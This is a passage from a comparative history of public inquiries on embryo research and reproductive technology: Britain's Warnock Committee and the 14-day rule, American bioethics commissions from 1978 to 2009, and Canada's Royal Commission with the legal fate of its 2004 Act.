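| Madeline Carriline, John Marshall, Jean Walker | Any experiments on human embryos |
| Scott Baker, A. O. Dyson, N. Edwards, Wendy Greengross | Creating embryos for research, though they accepted research on embryos left over from IVF |
| Wendy Greengross, David Davies | A complete ban on surrogacy agencies |

Three members of the committee, Carriline, Marshall and Walker, thought it wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it, so the committee split thirteen to three on whether to allow research at all. It split nine to seven on whether to allow embryos to be created for research. If two of the nine had changed their minds, one of the committee's most controversial recommendations would have been reversed.

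Warnock considered the disagreement an advantage. She wrote in 1985 that a unanimous committee would not have represented the public and might have looked biased. The dissents did little to win over opponents of embryo research. The anti-abortion group LIFE called them "woefully weak-kneed" because they avoided arguing from strict principle.

### From report to Act, 1984–1990

The government invited comments on the report before taking it to Parliament. Hammond-Browning found 101 responses that dealt with embryo research. Of these, 49 clearly disagreed with the recommendations and 35 agreed. She adds that people who dislike a report are more likely to write in.

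A few organisations had changed their position. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which had called experiments on embryos unethical in 1983, now reported that its 12,000 members could not agree, and it looked to the proposed licensing authority for guidance. The Baptist Union and the Presbyterian Church in Ireland had been willing to accept research that benefited the embryo itself, but now rejected all embryo research. Hammond-Browning attributes all three changes mainly to a better understanding of the science, which is a weak explanation because the organisations moved in opposite directions.

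Parliament acted first on surrogacy. The committee's majority had recommended outlawing the agencies that arranged it. In January 1985 newspapers gave heavy coverage to Kim Cotton, a British woman whom an agency had paid to carry a baby for a couple from abroad. By July Parliament had passed the Surrogacy Arrangements Act, which banned only commercial agencies. Ministers could evidently legislate within a year when the public was alarmed and most politicians agreed.

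Enoch Powell, a former minister and by then an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced a private member's bill, one without the government's backing, to make research on IVF embryos a crime. The Commons supported it by 238 votes to 66 in February 1985. But such bills get very little debating time, and Powell's opponents used procedural manoeuvres to delay it until the time ran out.

The vote frightened scientists. Without waiting for legislation, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority. It had no legal powers, but it applied the committee's proposals to laboratories, including the 14-day limit, and required the consent of the people whose eggs and sperm researchers used. Scientists complied, so supporters of research could now describe a system that already worked. Several scholars cited by Matthews and Gallego Marquez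 think the voluntary scheme helped bring about the eventual law.

Scientists also began to campaign. The sociologist Michael Mulkay, whose history of the debate Hammond-Browning relies on here, found that the journal *Nature* took a more active part in defending embryo research, while a new group called Progress worked to increase public support for it. McLaren and Warnock explained the report to MPs. McLaren also proposed calling the embryo a "pre-embryo" until the streak formed. According to BioNews, Warnock recalled at a conference that the committee had dropped this idea because it could imply that the early embryo was insignificant.

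The case for research also changed. Mulkay found that the control of genetic disease was a minor theme in the early debates but often the central topic of later speeches for research. In April 1990, days before the decisive vote, doctors in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid inherited disease. MPs could now think of families who wanted a healthy child, after earlier hearing mostly about experiments.

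Ministers would not choose a side, although Matthews and Gallego Marquez report that the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, favoured legislation based on the Warnock report. The bill they introduced in late 1989 contained two alternative clauses on research. One allowed licensed research on embryos up to 14 days old. The other banned any work on an embryo except to prepare it for transfer to a woman. Members of both houses had a free vote, in which parties do not tell them how to vote. The House of Lords chose the first clause by about three to one. On 23 April 1990 the Commons chose it too, by 364 votes to 193.

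The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law on 1 November 1990. It lets scientists create embryos for research, as the narrow majority of the committee had wanted, and makes it a crime to create or use an embryo outside the body without a licence. It also established the HFEA, which licenses and inspects IVF clinics and research laboratories. Cave (2023), in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*, notes that the regulator has since survived proposals to abolish it or merge it with other bodies.

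### How much the report contributed

It is easier to show that Parliament adopted the committee's recommendations than to show how much the committee influenced the law. In its notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, which revised the law, the government says Parliament passed the 1990 Act "after consideration of" the report, a phrase that would fit almost any degree of influence.

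The 14-day limit predated the committee. An American advisory board had recommended it in 1979, and the British Medical Association proposed it to the committee. The statutory regulator is more plausibly the committee's own contribution. It was the report's first recommendation, and Britain could easily have adopted the limit without creating a special agency to oversee the research, as Matthews and Gallego Marquez observe several other countries did.

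The two Commons votes suggest that the report did not win over Parliament by itself. In 1985, seven months after it appeared, 22 per cent of the MPs who voted on Powell's bill sided with research. In 1990, 65 per cent of those voting did. Some of this change may reflect who voted, because turnout rose from 304 MPs to 557 and there was a general election in between. But the swing is too large to ignore, and the report had not changed. Mulkay attributes the swing to the scientists' united front and to growing divisions among their religious opponents. Warnock thought the delay itself had helped, by giving the public time to get used to embryo research.

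But the campaign depended heavily on the report. The Voluntary Licensing Authority took its standards from it, supporters of research could defend an agreed set of limits instead of arguing over their own, and ministers could draft a bill from an official inquiry's proposals. Without the committee, MPs might well have banned research in the mid-1980s, or it might have continued under professional guidelines alone. A permissive law with its own regulator seems less likely. The committee largely determined what that law would contain, but whether it passed depended on the politics of the next six years. With a little more parliamentary time, Powell's bill might have passed, and historians might now cite the Warnock Committee as a commission that Parliament ignored.

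### Was the limit arbitrary?

Immanuel Jakobovits, Britain's Chief Rabbi, complained in 1984 that the committee had set its compromise "at some random point" between what was acceptable and what was criminal. Some supporters of research were unhappy too. The British Humanist Society wanted no legal limit. It argued that a limit would either obstruct legitimate research now or, if set beyond what scientists could yet do, rest on ignorance and perhaps obstruct research later. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists wanted ministers to supervise the limit so that Parliament would not have to fix it in law.

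Warnock partly accepted the criticism. She wrote in 2017 that the committee had not chosen the number at random, but that it "might have been a different number, though not very greatly different". The same is true of most legal limits on something that changes gradually, such as the voting age, which has to be set somewhere even though no one becomes fit to vote overnight at eighteen.

The philosopher John Harris had a more serious objection. If an embryo matters because it could become a person, it has that potential before the streak appears as well as afterwards. The streak only shows how many people might develop. Choosing a slightly different day would not answer him, because he doubts that the streak matters morally at all. Those who want to protect embryos from conception onwards make the same point.

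The committee's best defence is that it sought a rule that people with different beliefs could live with. Hammond-Browning quotes the bioethicist Sarah Chan, who credits a "fortuitous intersection": most of the useful research could be done before day 14, much of the public cared about features that develop later, and individuality offered a "superficially plausible" place to stop. This explains why the compromise held, but it gives someone who believes the embryo is a person no reason to accept the rule.

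Harris also accused the committee of evasion for refusing to say when life begins to matter. Hammond-Browning replies that the members would never have agreed on an answer, so the report might never have appeared. And if the committee had answered that the embryo has full moral status from conception, and Parliament had accepted this, the Abortion Act of 1967 could hardly have survived. This reply seems right about the politics, but the refusal also means that the law rests on a moral judgement the committee never fully defended.

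### Did the committee favour researchers?

LIFE thought so, and called the committee's treatment of the case against research "inadequate to the point of dishonesty". The committee has some defence against this charge. Doctors and scientists were a minority of its members, and its chair was neither a doctor nor a scientist. It published the objections of members who opposed research. It also proposed criminal penalties, which researchers had not faced before.

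The critics have a point about McLaren, though. She taught her colleagues the biology, and they had nobody of equal standing on the committee to check her account against. She also supplied much of the case for the limit and later promoted the report to MPs. Her employer, the Medical Research Council, funded biomedical research and gave evidence to the committee. There is no sign that she misled anyone, and the committee needed an embryologist.

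The limit also barely restricted research at the time, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for anything like 14 days. In return for accepting it, scientists gained legal protection for the work they could do. In 2015 Hammond-Browning saw no serious calls to extend the limit, which she took to show that the early fears about its rigidity had been misplaced. A year later two research teams grew embryos almost to the limit and had to stop. Scientists and other scholars then began to question the limit.

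### Proposals to extend the limit

The limit was still 14 days in December 2026, but Parliament faced two formal proposals to change it. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced the first at a conference in 2024. In a speech published by the HFEA, Thompson acknowledged that some people oppose all embryo research and that others want scientists to learn more about the first 14 days before going further, but the HFEA concluded that the case for extension was stronger.

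The other proposal came from the non-governmental Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which began its review in early 2025. In February 2026 it announced a meeting of more than 100 members of the public to learn about the rule and discuss its future (*Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’*, 2026). On 8 December it recommended a new upper limit of 30 days (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2026). This would let scientists study how organs begin to form and how the neural tube closes, which develops into the brain and spinal cord. The council hopes this research will lead to fewer miscarriages and more successful IVF.

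The proposal is more complicated than the existing rule. Anyone who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a particular time limit for the project, which the HFEA would then enforce as a condition of the licence. The limit would differ between laboratories, so it would be less simple than a single limit of 14 or even 30 days. The system would rely more on the regulator's judgement than Warnock's did.

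Reactions were divided in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. The developmental biologist Robin Lovell-Badge welcomed the extension because so little is known about the embryo between days 14 and 30. Norah Fogarty of King's College London argued that the public supports research into miscarriage and congenital conditions, and that scientists must study the stages at which these arise. Anna Smajdor, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, pointed out that the public had heard about the benefits from scientists, who stand to gain most directly from the change. She said scientists had also promised cures from embryonic stem cells, and that those promises now seem exaggerated. She wondered whether the rule had ever been a moral constraint, or had only signalled that some things were off limits when scientists couldn't do them anyway.

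Smajdor's history is largely right, but it doesn't settle whether the limit should stay. The rule now prevents experiments that scientists couldn't have done in 1990, so Parliament has to decide for the first time how much that restraint is worth. Supporters of extension also can't simply reuse the committee's reasons. By day 30 the embryo can no longer split into twins and its nervous system has begun to form, so their case has to rest much more on the expected benefits. Warnock herself opposed an extension in her last years. She thought that scientists should first make use of the second week of development, which they had only just become able to study, and that the public needed time to understand the research.

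## American advisory bodies on embryos, stem cells and cloning, 1978–2009

The 14-day limit on human embryo research, which Britain made law in 1990, first appeared in an American report. In May 1979 the Ethics Advisory Board, thirteen people who advised the federal health department, found such research acceptable up to 14 days after fertilisation. The department took no action on the report and dissolved the board the next year. Matthews and Gallego Marquez note that the United States never wrote the limit into law, though American scientists still follow it.

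Several more American bodies studied embryos, stem cells or cloning over the next thirty years, and most of their main proposals failed too. Abortion politics, the usual explanation, accounts for much of this but not all of it.

### How a missing board stopped the funding

In August 1975 the health department issued its regulations on fetal research. The National Commission had not dealt with IVF, so the department set a procedure for it instead of rules. It would fund no project involving human IVF until an ethics board had reviewed it and advised on whether it was ethically acceptable. The advice did not have to be favourable, but a board had to give it, and the department had no board until September 1977. The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) calls the result a "de facto moratorium".

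The board's first IVF case was an application from Vanderbilt University. Just after the board agreed to review it, the first IVF baby was born in England, and the health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the board to consider IVF in general. The board held eleven public hearings around the country and received more than 2,000 letters, postcards and statements.

The board concluded that an embryo deserves "profound respect" but not necessarily the full rights of a person. It considered research acceptable if the main aim was to make IVF safe and effective, the donors of eggs and sperm had consented, and no embryo was kept alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days. The board tied that limit to the end of implantation. Britain's Warnock Committee later chose the same limit based on the appearance of the primitive streak.

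The board defined "acceptable" research as "ethically defensible but still legitimately controverted", not as clearly right. It also declined to say how much money, if any, the department should spend, and sent the Vanderbilt application back to the NIH for further review. A health secretary who wanted to avoid the subject could therefore agree with the whole report and still fund nothing. Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* nevertheless described the situation as "about to change".

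The Office of Technology Assessment attributes the board's closure in 1980 partly to policymakers' mistaken belief that it did the same job as the newly created President's Commission. The board reviewed particular research projects, while the commission studied broad questions. Congress persuaded the department to divert the board's budget to the commission, although the commission eventually got its money from elsewhere.

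The 1975 rule stayed in force after the board had gone, so the department could not fund projects that needed the board's advice. Knowing this, scientists held back more than 100 applications between 1980 and 1987, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. No politician had to defend a ban on funding, because nobody had voted for one. In 1988 the department promised a new board and published a draft charter. Most commenters were in favour, but nobody signed the final version before President Reagan left office, and the next administration did not revive it.

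In Britain, research would have remained legal if Parliament had done nothing, so opponents needed a new law to stop it. In the United States, supporters needed the government to act, because inaction kept federal money away. The Warnock Committee also asked for a statute and a regulator, which gave ministers something to put in a bill. The American board asked for a model law only on the legal status of children born through IVF.

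The American halt applied only to federal money. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Ethical Issues in Human Stem Cell Research* (1999) points out that privately funded embryo research had no federal ethical oversight, and that most states did not restrict it. American policy was therefore stricter than Britain's on public funding but much looser on privately funded research.

### The committee that never reported

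Congress tried to create its own advisory body in 1985. Twelve members of Congress, half from each chamber and half from each party, would form a Biomedical Ethics Board. They would appoint a fourteen-member Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee to do the work. Its first three topics were human genetic engineering, fetal research, and the feeding of dying patients.

Congressional leaders took nearly a year to appoint the board, and the board took about another two and a half years to appoint the committee. The committee first met in September 1988, less than a week before it was due to expire. Congress extended it for a year, and it met again in February 1989. Then the senators on the board split over abortion and could not agree on a chairman. Congress cut the committee's budget and made the money conditional on a complete board. When the committee closed in September 1989, it had two full-time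 staff and had produced no reports.

Equal representation was meant to make the committee acceptable to both parties, but it also let either side stop the work. The National Commission had been just as divided over abortion, but its members could start work without first agreeing.

### The 1994 panel on embryo research

In 1993 Congress removed the rule that required a board's advice, which allowed the director of the NIH, Harold Varmus, to fund embryo research. He convened a Human Embryo Research Panel to advise him on which projects to support. The panel sorted research into acceptable, unacceptable and needing further review. Patricia King, a law professor who helped to lead it, summarised its reasoning in The Scientist's *Enduring Questions*: the research promised large benefits, the early embryo deserved serious moral consideration but not the status of a child, and federal funding would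 bring consistent ethical review. The panel, too, settled on a general limit of 14 days.

The panel's most controversial conclusion was that scientists could also be allowed to create embryos for certain kinds of research. It reported at a bad time, in September 1994, when President Clinton was trying to save his health care reform. Time's *Brave New Embryos* predicted that members of Congress who already disliked the reform's coverage of abortion would be doubly upset. In November the Republicans won both houses of Congress.

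On 1 December Varmus received the panel's report, which his advisory committee had approved. The next day Clinton (1994), in *Statement on Federal Funding of Research on Human Embryos*, refused to let federal money pay for creating embryos and promised a new national bioethics commission. Hoke's *President's Action On Embryos Drawing Fire From Scientists* reports that many scientists thought Clinton was trying to appease the new Congress.

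Clinton had left the rest of the panel's advice alone, so Varmus decided that the NIH could fund research on embryos left over from IVF. Most of the panel's advice was government policy for about a year, but the NIH had not funded any projects under it when Congress added a condition, called a rider, to the bill that funded the health department. The rider barred the department from spending that money on creating embryos for research or on research that destroyed embryos. It applied for only one year, but Congress kept renewing it.

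### Cloning and stem cells under Clinton

Clinton created the commission he had promised, the National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC), by executive order in October 1995, and it first met in 1996. Harold Shapiro, the president of Princeton University, chaired it. By 1999 it had seventeen members. Most were academics, and the others included a biotechnology executive and the head of a mental health charity.

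In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult sheep's cell. Clinton gave NBAC 90 days to report on human cloning. According to Baptist Press, which cited a news agency, the members met five times and took two extra weeks to try to reach a consensus. They agreed that trying to clone a child would be dangerous for the child and for the woman carrying it, whatever each of them thought of cloning in itself.

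Because an argument from safety holds only until the technique becomes safe, NBAC recommended that Congress ban the cloning of children for three to five years and then reconsider. It saw no ethical problem in cloning DNA, cells or animals under existing rules. On 9 June, the day NBAC delivered its report, the White House (1997) announced a bill that closely followed this advice. The bill would ban the cloning of children for five years and have NBAC report again after four and a half.

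Congress did not pass the proposed ban. Hardly anyone in Congress wanted to allow cloned babies, but members disagreed about whether a ban should also cover cloned embryos for research. NBAC had agreed so quickly partly because it set that question aside. It had also recommended that the government continue to withhold federal money from attempts to clone a person. That recommendation counts as adopted, but Clinton had stopped such funding within days of the news about Dolly, before NBAC had studied the subject.

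The government found a way to manage without the stem cell report's main recommendation. In November 1998 scientists reported isolating human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into nearly any type of cell. Obtaining them meant destroying an embryo. Clinton asked NBAC for a thorough review, and the health department's chief lawyer, Harriet Rabb, separately considered whether the rider applied. She concluded that a stem cell is not an embryo, so the NIH could pay for research on the cells as long as somebody else had paid to extract them.

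NBAC recommended federal funding for both extracting the cells and using them, because it did not think the difference should decide who got federal money. It limited the sources to embryos left over from fertility treatment and tissue from aborted fetuses. The recommendation required Congress to make an exception to the rider. On 14 July 1999, about two months before NBAC published its report, the White House thanked NBAC's members for their hard work in its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1999), but said that "No other legal actions are necessary at this time" because the private sector would supply the cells.

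NBAC's position was more consistent, since a scientist who uses the cells depends on someone having destroyed the embryo. But acting on Rabb's opinion didn't require a vote in Congress. The NIH issued guidelines based on her opinion in August 2000, but it hadn't awarded any grants under them when a new president took office.

### RAND's count of 120 recommendations

NBAC closed in 2001 after issuing six reports with 120 recommendations. RAND then traced how the president, Congress, federal agencies, professional societies, foundations, other countries and international bodies responded to each report.

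According to RAND's *The National Bioethics Advisory Commission* (2003), none of NBAC's recommendations had led to legislation. But the agencies that funded much of the federal research on people, especially the NIH, had adopted several and issued guidelines based on them. NBAC thus had some success with officials who could change their own practice without legislation.

The study measured adoption rather than influence, and two years is a short time to judge a report on research rules. Its author, Elisa Eiseman, had been a science consultant to NBAC, but that makes her finding about Congress more believable, because the finding is unflattering to the commission.

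Later assessments are more favorable. In *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission*, Wolf, Charo and colleagues credit NBAC with informing current policies on stored human tissue and on medical trials in poor countries. Charo and one of her co-authors, Alexander Capron, had been members of NBAC.

### The President's Council on Bioethics

On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on embryonic stem cells only if scientists had extracted them by that date. In the same address, he said he would appoint a council on bioethics under Leon Kass. He signed the order creating the council in November, and it first met in January 2002, so it can't have influenced the funding decision people most often remember it for.

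Kass, a biologist and philosopher at the University of Chicago, had been one of the first prominent American critics of IVF in the early 1970s. The council's eighteen members included scientists, doctors, lawyers, philosophers and a newspaper columnist. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan complained in *Free the National Bioethics Commission* (2003) that the White House had chosen them to reflect Bush's opposition to abortion. He also accused Bush of deciding his positions on stem cells and cloning without waiting for the council's advice.

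The dates support the second complaint. Bush urged the Senate to ban all human cloning, including cloning embryos for research, in April 2002, and the council's first report, *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*, came out in July. The council's members unanimously opposed cloning to produce children. On cloning for research, ten wanted a four-year moratorium and seven wanted to allow it under regulation.

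That vote makes Caplan's first complaint harder to accept in full. A council chosen purely for loyalty would not have had seven members against the president, and even the majority stopped short of the permanent ban he wanted. Still, most members leaned toward his position, and the president had already told the Senate what to do. Congress enacted neither the ban nor the moratorium.

The council returned to embryo research in *Reproduction and Responsibility* (2004), which proposed a limit on how long scientists could let embryos develop. The limit was close to the one the Ethics Advisory Board had suggested twenty-five years earlier. Yuval Levin, the council's deputy staff director, said in The Scientist's *Panel limits use of embryos* that the recommendations "don't limit research as it's practiced now", because most of the embryos in use were only five or six days old. Wolf and colleagues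 think the council's most influential work was on the use of medicine to enhance healthy people.

In March 2009 President Obama lifted Bush's restriction on stem cell research. The NIH could then fund work on newer cells from leftover embryos, but the rider still prevented it from paying to extract the cells. This was roughly half of what NBAC had recommended ten years before. Obama closed the council that year.

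### Did abortion politics decide the outcome?

The 1988 panel on transplanting fetal tissue was chaired by Arlin Adams, a conservative judge who opposed abortion, yet a large majority of its members accepted the research. Charo reports in *La Pénible Valse Hésitation* that a draft White House order banning the research leaked just before the panel's first hearing. The health secretary later refused to fund it, relying on the dissenters' argument that it would lead to more abortions. Congress voted to overturn the ban in 1992, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed the bill and Congress lacked the votes to override him. President Clinton ended the ban two days after taking office.

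Abortion also ended the congressional committee, and it probably explains why no administration revived the Ethics Advisory Board in the 1980s. But other advice from the period had different results:

| Advice | Close to the abortion dispute? | Who had to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for fetal research, 1975 | Yes | Health department | Regulations within three months |
| Embryo research, 1979 | Yes | Health department | No decision |
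| Definition of death, 1981 | Only slightly | State legislatures | Most states changed their law |
| Fetal tissue transplants, 1988 | Yes | Health department | Refused, then accepted in 1993 |
| Embryo research, 1994 | Yes | NIH | President refused part, Congress blocked the rest |
| Ban on cloning children, 1997 | Indirectly | Congress | No federal law |
| Stem cell research, 1999 | Yes | Congress | No exception to the rider |

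The fetal research report is the hardest to reconcile with the abortion explanation, because it succeeded even though the National Commission was divided over abortion. Delay gave opponents what they wanted in 1979, but not in this case, because the moratorium was due to end once the commission had reported and the health secretary had a duty to respond.

The politics may simply have been easier in 1975. By the mid-1980s, according to Charo, the anti-abortion movement had widened its aims to include fetal tissue and IVF, and the Reagan White House owed it a favour after two elections. A law like the one of 1974 might well have failed ten years later. The successes of the President's Commission don't rule this out, because the commission avoided abortion while taking on almost every other controversial subject in bioethics.

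NBAC's record is better evidence that abortion politics wasn't the only reason Congress didn't legislate. Four of NBAC's six reports had little to do with embryos. They dealt with research on people with mental disorders, stored human tissue, trials in developing countries and the general protection of research subjects. Congress passed no law based on those reports either, probably because it was under little pressure to act.

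Other countries also argued about abortion and still legislated, as Britain did in 1990. In France, Charo reports, abortion opponents attacked the proposed bioethics laws, but the National Assembly passed them by a large majority in 1992 and the Senate followed in January 1994. The process took more than a decade, since the national committee whose opinions the laws drew on had begun work in 1983. Charo thinks the French succeeded partly because politicians and doctors could agree among themselves, while American commissions had to deal with organised public campaigns.

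Most of the opposition to embryo research seems to have come from abortion politics, but American procedures made that opposition unusually effective. A missing board, an unsigned charter or a rider in a budget bill could stop federal funding without a separate vote on whether the research was wrong. Supporters needed the president, Congress and the health department to agree at the same time, which they rarely did.

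### The position in 2026

Obama replaced the council with a Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, which worked on subjects such as synthetic biology and Ebola and closed in 2017. President Trump did not replace it in his first term. About five years after it closed, Wolf and colleagues urged President Biden to create a new commission and suggested pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence in medicine as topics. The United States still seems to have no national bioethics commission in 2026.

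## Canada's Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies

Canada used one inquiry to try to settle most of the questions that American panels had taken up separately. In October 1989 the federal government appointed the Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies, an ad hoc commission that reported in November 1993. Parliament did not pass a law broadly following its proposals until March 2004. Six years later the Supreme Court struck down most of the law's licensing system.

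### A wide mandate and a large research programme

The pressure for a commission came largely from women's groups. Canada had a growing fertility industry and hardly any rules for it. The National Action Committee on the Status of Women, the country's main feminist umbrella organisation, feared that doctors and scientists would gain more control over women's bodies, and it joined a coalition that lobbied for a royal commission. *The Politics of "Choice"* (Daley, 2011) describes the committee's bad relationship with Brian Mulroney's Progressive Conservative government, which had cut its funding and was refusing to meet it. Mulroney still agreed to the commission.

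Ministers asked the commission to recommend "what policies and safeguards should be applied", the same words Britain had used for the Warnock Committee. But the Canadian mandate was much wider, covering the causes and prevention of infertility, prenatal testing, gene therapy, fetal tissue transplants, surrogacy, court orders against pregnant women, patents, and the effects of all this on women's health. It did not oblige the government to respond.

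Patricia Baird, a paediatrician and professor of medical genetics at the University of British Columbia, chaired the commission. It had a budget of $24.7 million, and the government extended its deadline twice. In the autumn of 1990 it held public hearings from Whitehorse, in the Yukon, to St. John's, Newfoundland. It also surveyed more than 15,000 people and ran free telephone lines. According to its report, *Proceed with Care* (1993), more than 40,000 Canadians took part, and over 300 researchers produced work that filled 15 volumes.

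Much of this research was new. Nobody had previously collected national figures on infertility, and the commission found that 7 per cent of couples had not conceived after two years without contraception. Its survey of clinics found that some used sperm from donors they had not tested for HIV, and others kept no proper records of a child's origins. Baird later told MPs that over half the clinics had not followed the profession's voluntary guidelines on donor insemination.

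### The lawsuit and the dismissals

Four of the seven original members, Maureen McTeer, Louise Vandelac, Martin Hébert and Bruce Hatfield, came to believe that Baird was running the commission without them. They wanted to know how she and the staff had chosen the research topics, awarded the contracts and spent the money. By June 1990 they were complaining to the government's most senior official. Daley reports that Baird refused their repeated requests to meet without the staff, and that they then boycotted meetings, which left the commission without a quorum.

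Mulroney responded by appointing two more commissioners, Bartha Maria Knoppers and Susan McCutcheon, so that the others could carry on without the four. On 6 December 1991 the four sued Baird and the government, claiming they had been shut out of every important decision. Ten days later the government dismissed them, saying it had to protect "the continued viability of the Commission". Because they were no longer commissioners, they lost their grounds for the suit. Parliament had just adjourned for Christmas, so the opposition could not question ministers about the dismissals.

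The commission now had five members, all women. It had lost its only practising physician, Hatfield, and the two members most committed to a feminist approach, McTeer and Vandelac. Knoppers, one of the five, taught law at the University of Montreal, so Daley seems to be mistaken in adding that the commission had nobody from Quebec.

Daley's account relies heavily on the four commissioners' court papers and on writing by the commission's critics, and no court tested their claims. But complaints about secrecy also came from outside the commission. The Social Science Federation of Canada, which represented more than 15,000 researchers, asked how the commission awarded contracts and reviewed the results. It did not get the information it wanted and publicly questioned the integrity of the research. Some former staff published criticisms anonymously because they had signed confidentiality agreements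 and feared legal action.

The commission lost the support of the people who had asked for it because of the dispute. The National Action Committee and organisations of disabled women and of infertile people attacked the report when it came out. Diana Majury, reviewing it in *Is Care Enough*, wondered whether the exercise had been worthwhile and how much depth anyone could expect from "seven-or was it nine? well, ultimately five people".

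Some of the disappointment was unavoidable because these groups wanted incompatible things. The National Action Committee wanted tight restrictions, while the Infertility Awareness Association of Canada wanted publicly funded treatment and feared that regulation would limit it. Some infertile women had left the feminist movement over this disagreement. Still, a harmonious commission would have been harder to dismiss.

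### What the report proposed

*Proceed with Care* ran to 1,275 pages and made 293 recommendations to provinces, doctors, employers and school boards as well as to the federal government. The commissioners reduced these to two main demands and asked Ottawa to act on both at once.

The first was for criminal bans. The commission wanted Parliament to outlaw the sale of eggs, sperm, embryos and fetal tissue, paid surrogacy and the business of arranging it, cloning-related embryo research, and the creation of animal–human hybrids. It also wanted to criminalize forcing medical treatment on a pregnant woman.

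The second was for a permanent regulator, the National Reproductive Technologies Commission. It would have twelve members, normally at least half of them women, and would license five activities:

- collecting sperm and providing insemination
- IVF and related treatments
- prenatal diagnosis
- research on human embryos, which would have to stop at 14 days
- supplying fetal tissue

Licence hearings would be public, and clinics could not operate for profit. The commission also wanted clinics to offer treatments as routine care only where good evidence showed that they worked. In its view, IVF met that standard only for women with blocked fallopian tubes, and any other use should count as research.

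One member, Suzanne Rozell Scorsone, who worked for the Catholic archdiocese of Toronto, dissented on six subjects. She urged more caution about some of the technologies, and the commission printed over 90 pages of her objections and reasoning. Miller Chenier (1994), in *Reproductive Technologies*, a summary for members of Parliament, called the commission's report a major step towards regulation. But she criticised it for not questioning how science and medicine were organised, which made her doubt the evidence it relied on. Many feminist critics held similar views.

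### From moratorium to Act, 1995–2004

The government spent the first two years consulting provinces, territories and interested groups. In July 1995 the health minister called for a voluntary moratorium, without legal force, on nine practices. McTeer's *The Federal Government's Response* lists cloning human beings and growing an embryo outside the womb among them.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2010) lists the bills that followed and calls the process "long and arduous". The government's first attempt, Bill C-47 of 1996, contained only prohibitions and died when an election was called the next year. Two later bills against genetic manipulation, introduced by an individual member of Parliament, also failed.

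In 2001 the health minister, Allan Rock, sent a draft of a fuller law to a parliamentary committee. Baird supported it and reminded MPs that Canadians had been discussing the subject for over a decade (House of Commons, *HEAL Committee Meeting*, 2001). She said the law could be "fine-tuned over time", but the country needed a system. She described a Toronto clinic that in 1997 had offered to screen embryos for 27 supposedly genetic diseases, at about $8,000 a cycle. Paid surrogacy was still legal, and she had heard of more and more private clinics arranging it.

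Two versions of the fuller bill, C-56 and C-13, lapsed when parliamentary sessions ended in 2002 and 2003. The third, C-6, passed every stage in the Commons in a single day in February 2004 because MPs had already studied the earlier versions. It became law on 29 March as the Assisted Human Reproduction Act.

### The Supreme Court ruling and the end of the agency

Canada's constitution lets the federal Parliament make criminal law but leaves hospitals and most private-law matters to the provinces, so Parliament wrote the Act as criminal law. The Act banned some activities outright and made others, including most work with human eggs, sperm and embryos, a crime without a licence from a new federal agency.

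Quebec accepted the outright bans but argued that the rest was health regulation and therefore a provincial responsibility. Quebec's Court of Appeal agreed in June 2008. The federal government appealed, and in December 2010 the Supreme Court split four to four, with the ninth judge, Thomas Cromwell, agreeing partly with each side.

Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin and three colleagues would have upheld all the contested sections. They thought the Act was mainly meant to prevent immoral or dangerous practices, and that licensing was a way to separate these from beneficial ones. Four other judges thought those sections regulated a medical service. Cromwell mostly agreed with them, but he upheld the rules on donors' consent, on taking eggs or sperm from minors, and on reimbursing donors and surrogates. The Court struck down the main licensing rules and most of the system for collecting information.

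The commission's report was used in court against the regulator it had recommended. The four judges who opposed licensing pointed out that the commission had wanted safe treatment to be available to Canadians under national standards. This made the system look like health policy, whereas a criminal law must suppress an evil. McLachlin replied that the benefits mentioned in the report were not necessarily Parliament's aim. The commissioners had called the subject a matter of national concern and pointed to Parliament's general power to legislate for "peace, order, and good government". But the government defended the Act only as criminal law, so the Court did not decide whether that argument would have succeeded.

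The agency, Assisted Human Reproduction Canada, was established in 2006, but the sections that would have let it issue licences were still not in force when the Court ruled. Baylis (2011), in *Supreme Court of Canada Decision on the Assisted Human Reproduction Act*, saw an urgent need for action after the ruling. The government responded by closing the agency under a budget bill. *The need for regulation in the practice of human assisted reproduction* dates the closure to March 2013.

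The bans survived, but the authorities have rarely enforced them. Bubela, Kleiderman and colleagues (2019), in *Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act*, knew of only one prosecution, of a fertility business and its operator for paying surrogates and egg donors. They wanted exceptions for laboratory research such as gene editing, while keeping the 14-day limit. Their co-author Knoppers had signed the 1993 report.

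### Which parts of the Act came from the report

Most of the report's main proposals reappear in the Act:

| Proposal in 1993 | In the 2004 Act | After the 2010 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the sale of eggs, sperm and embryos | Yes | Unaffected |
| Ban paid surrogacy | Yes | Unaffected |
| Ban cloning research and animal–human hybrids | Yes, with some differences in scope | Unaffected |
| Stop embryo research at 14 days | Yes, as a criminal ban | Unaffected |
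| Prevent sex selection for non-medical reasons | Yes, as a criminal ban | Unaffected |
| License fertility treatment and embryo research nationally | Yes | Mostly struck down |
| Keep national records on donors and treatment | Yes | Mostly struck down |
| License prenatal diagnosis and the supply of fetal tissue | No | |
| Make forced treatment of pregnant women a crime | No | |

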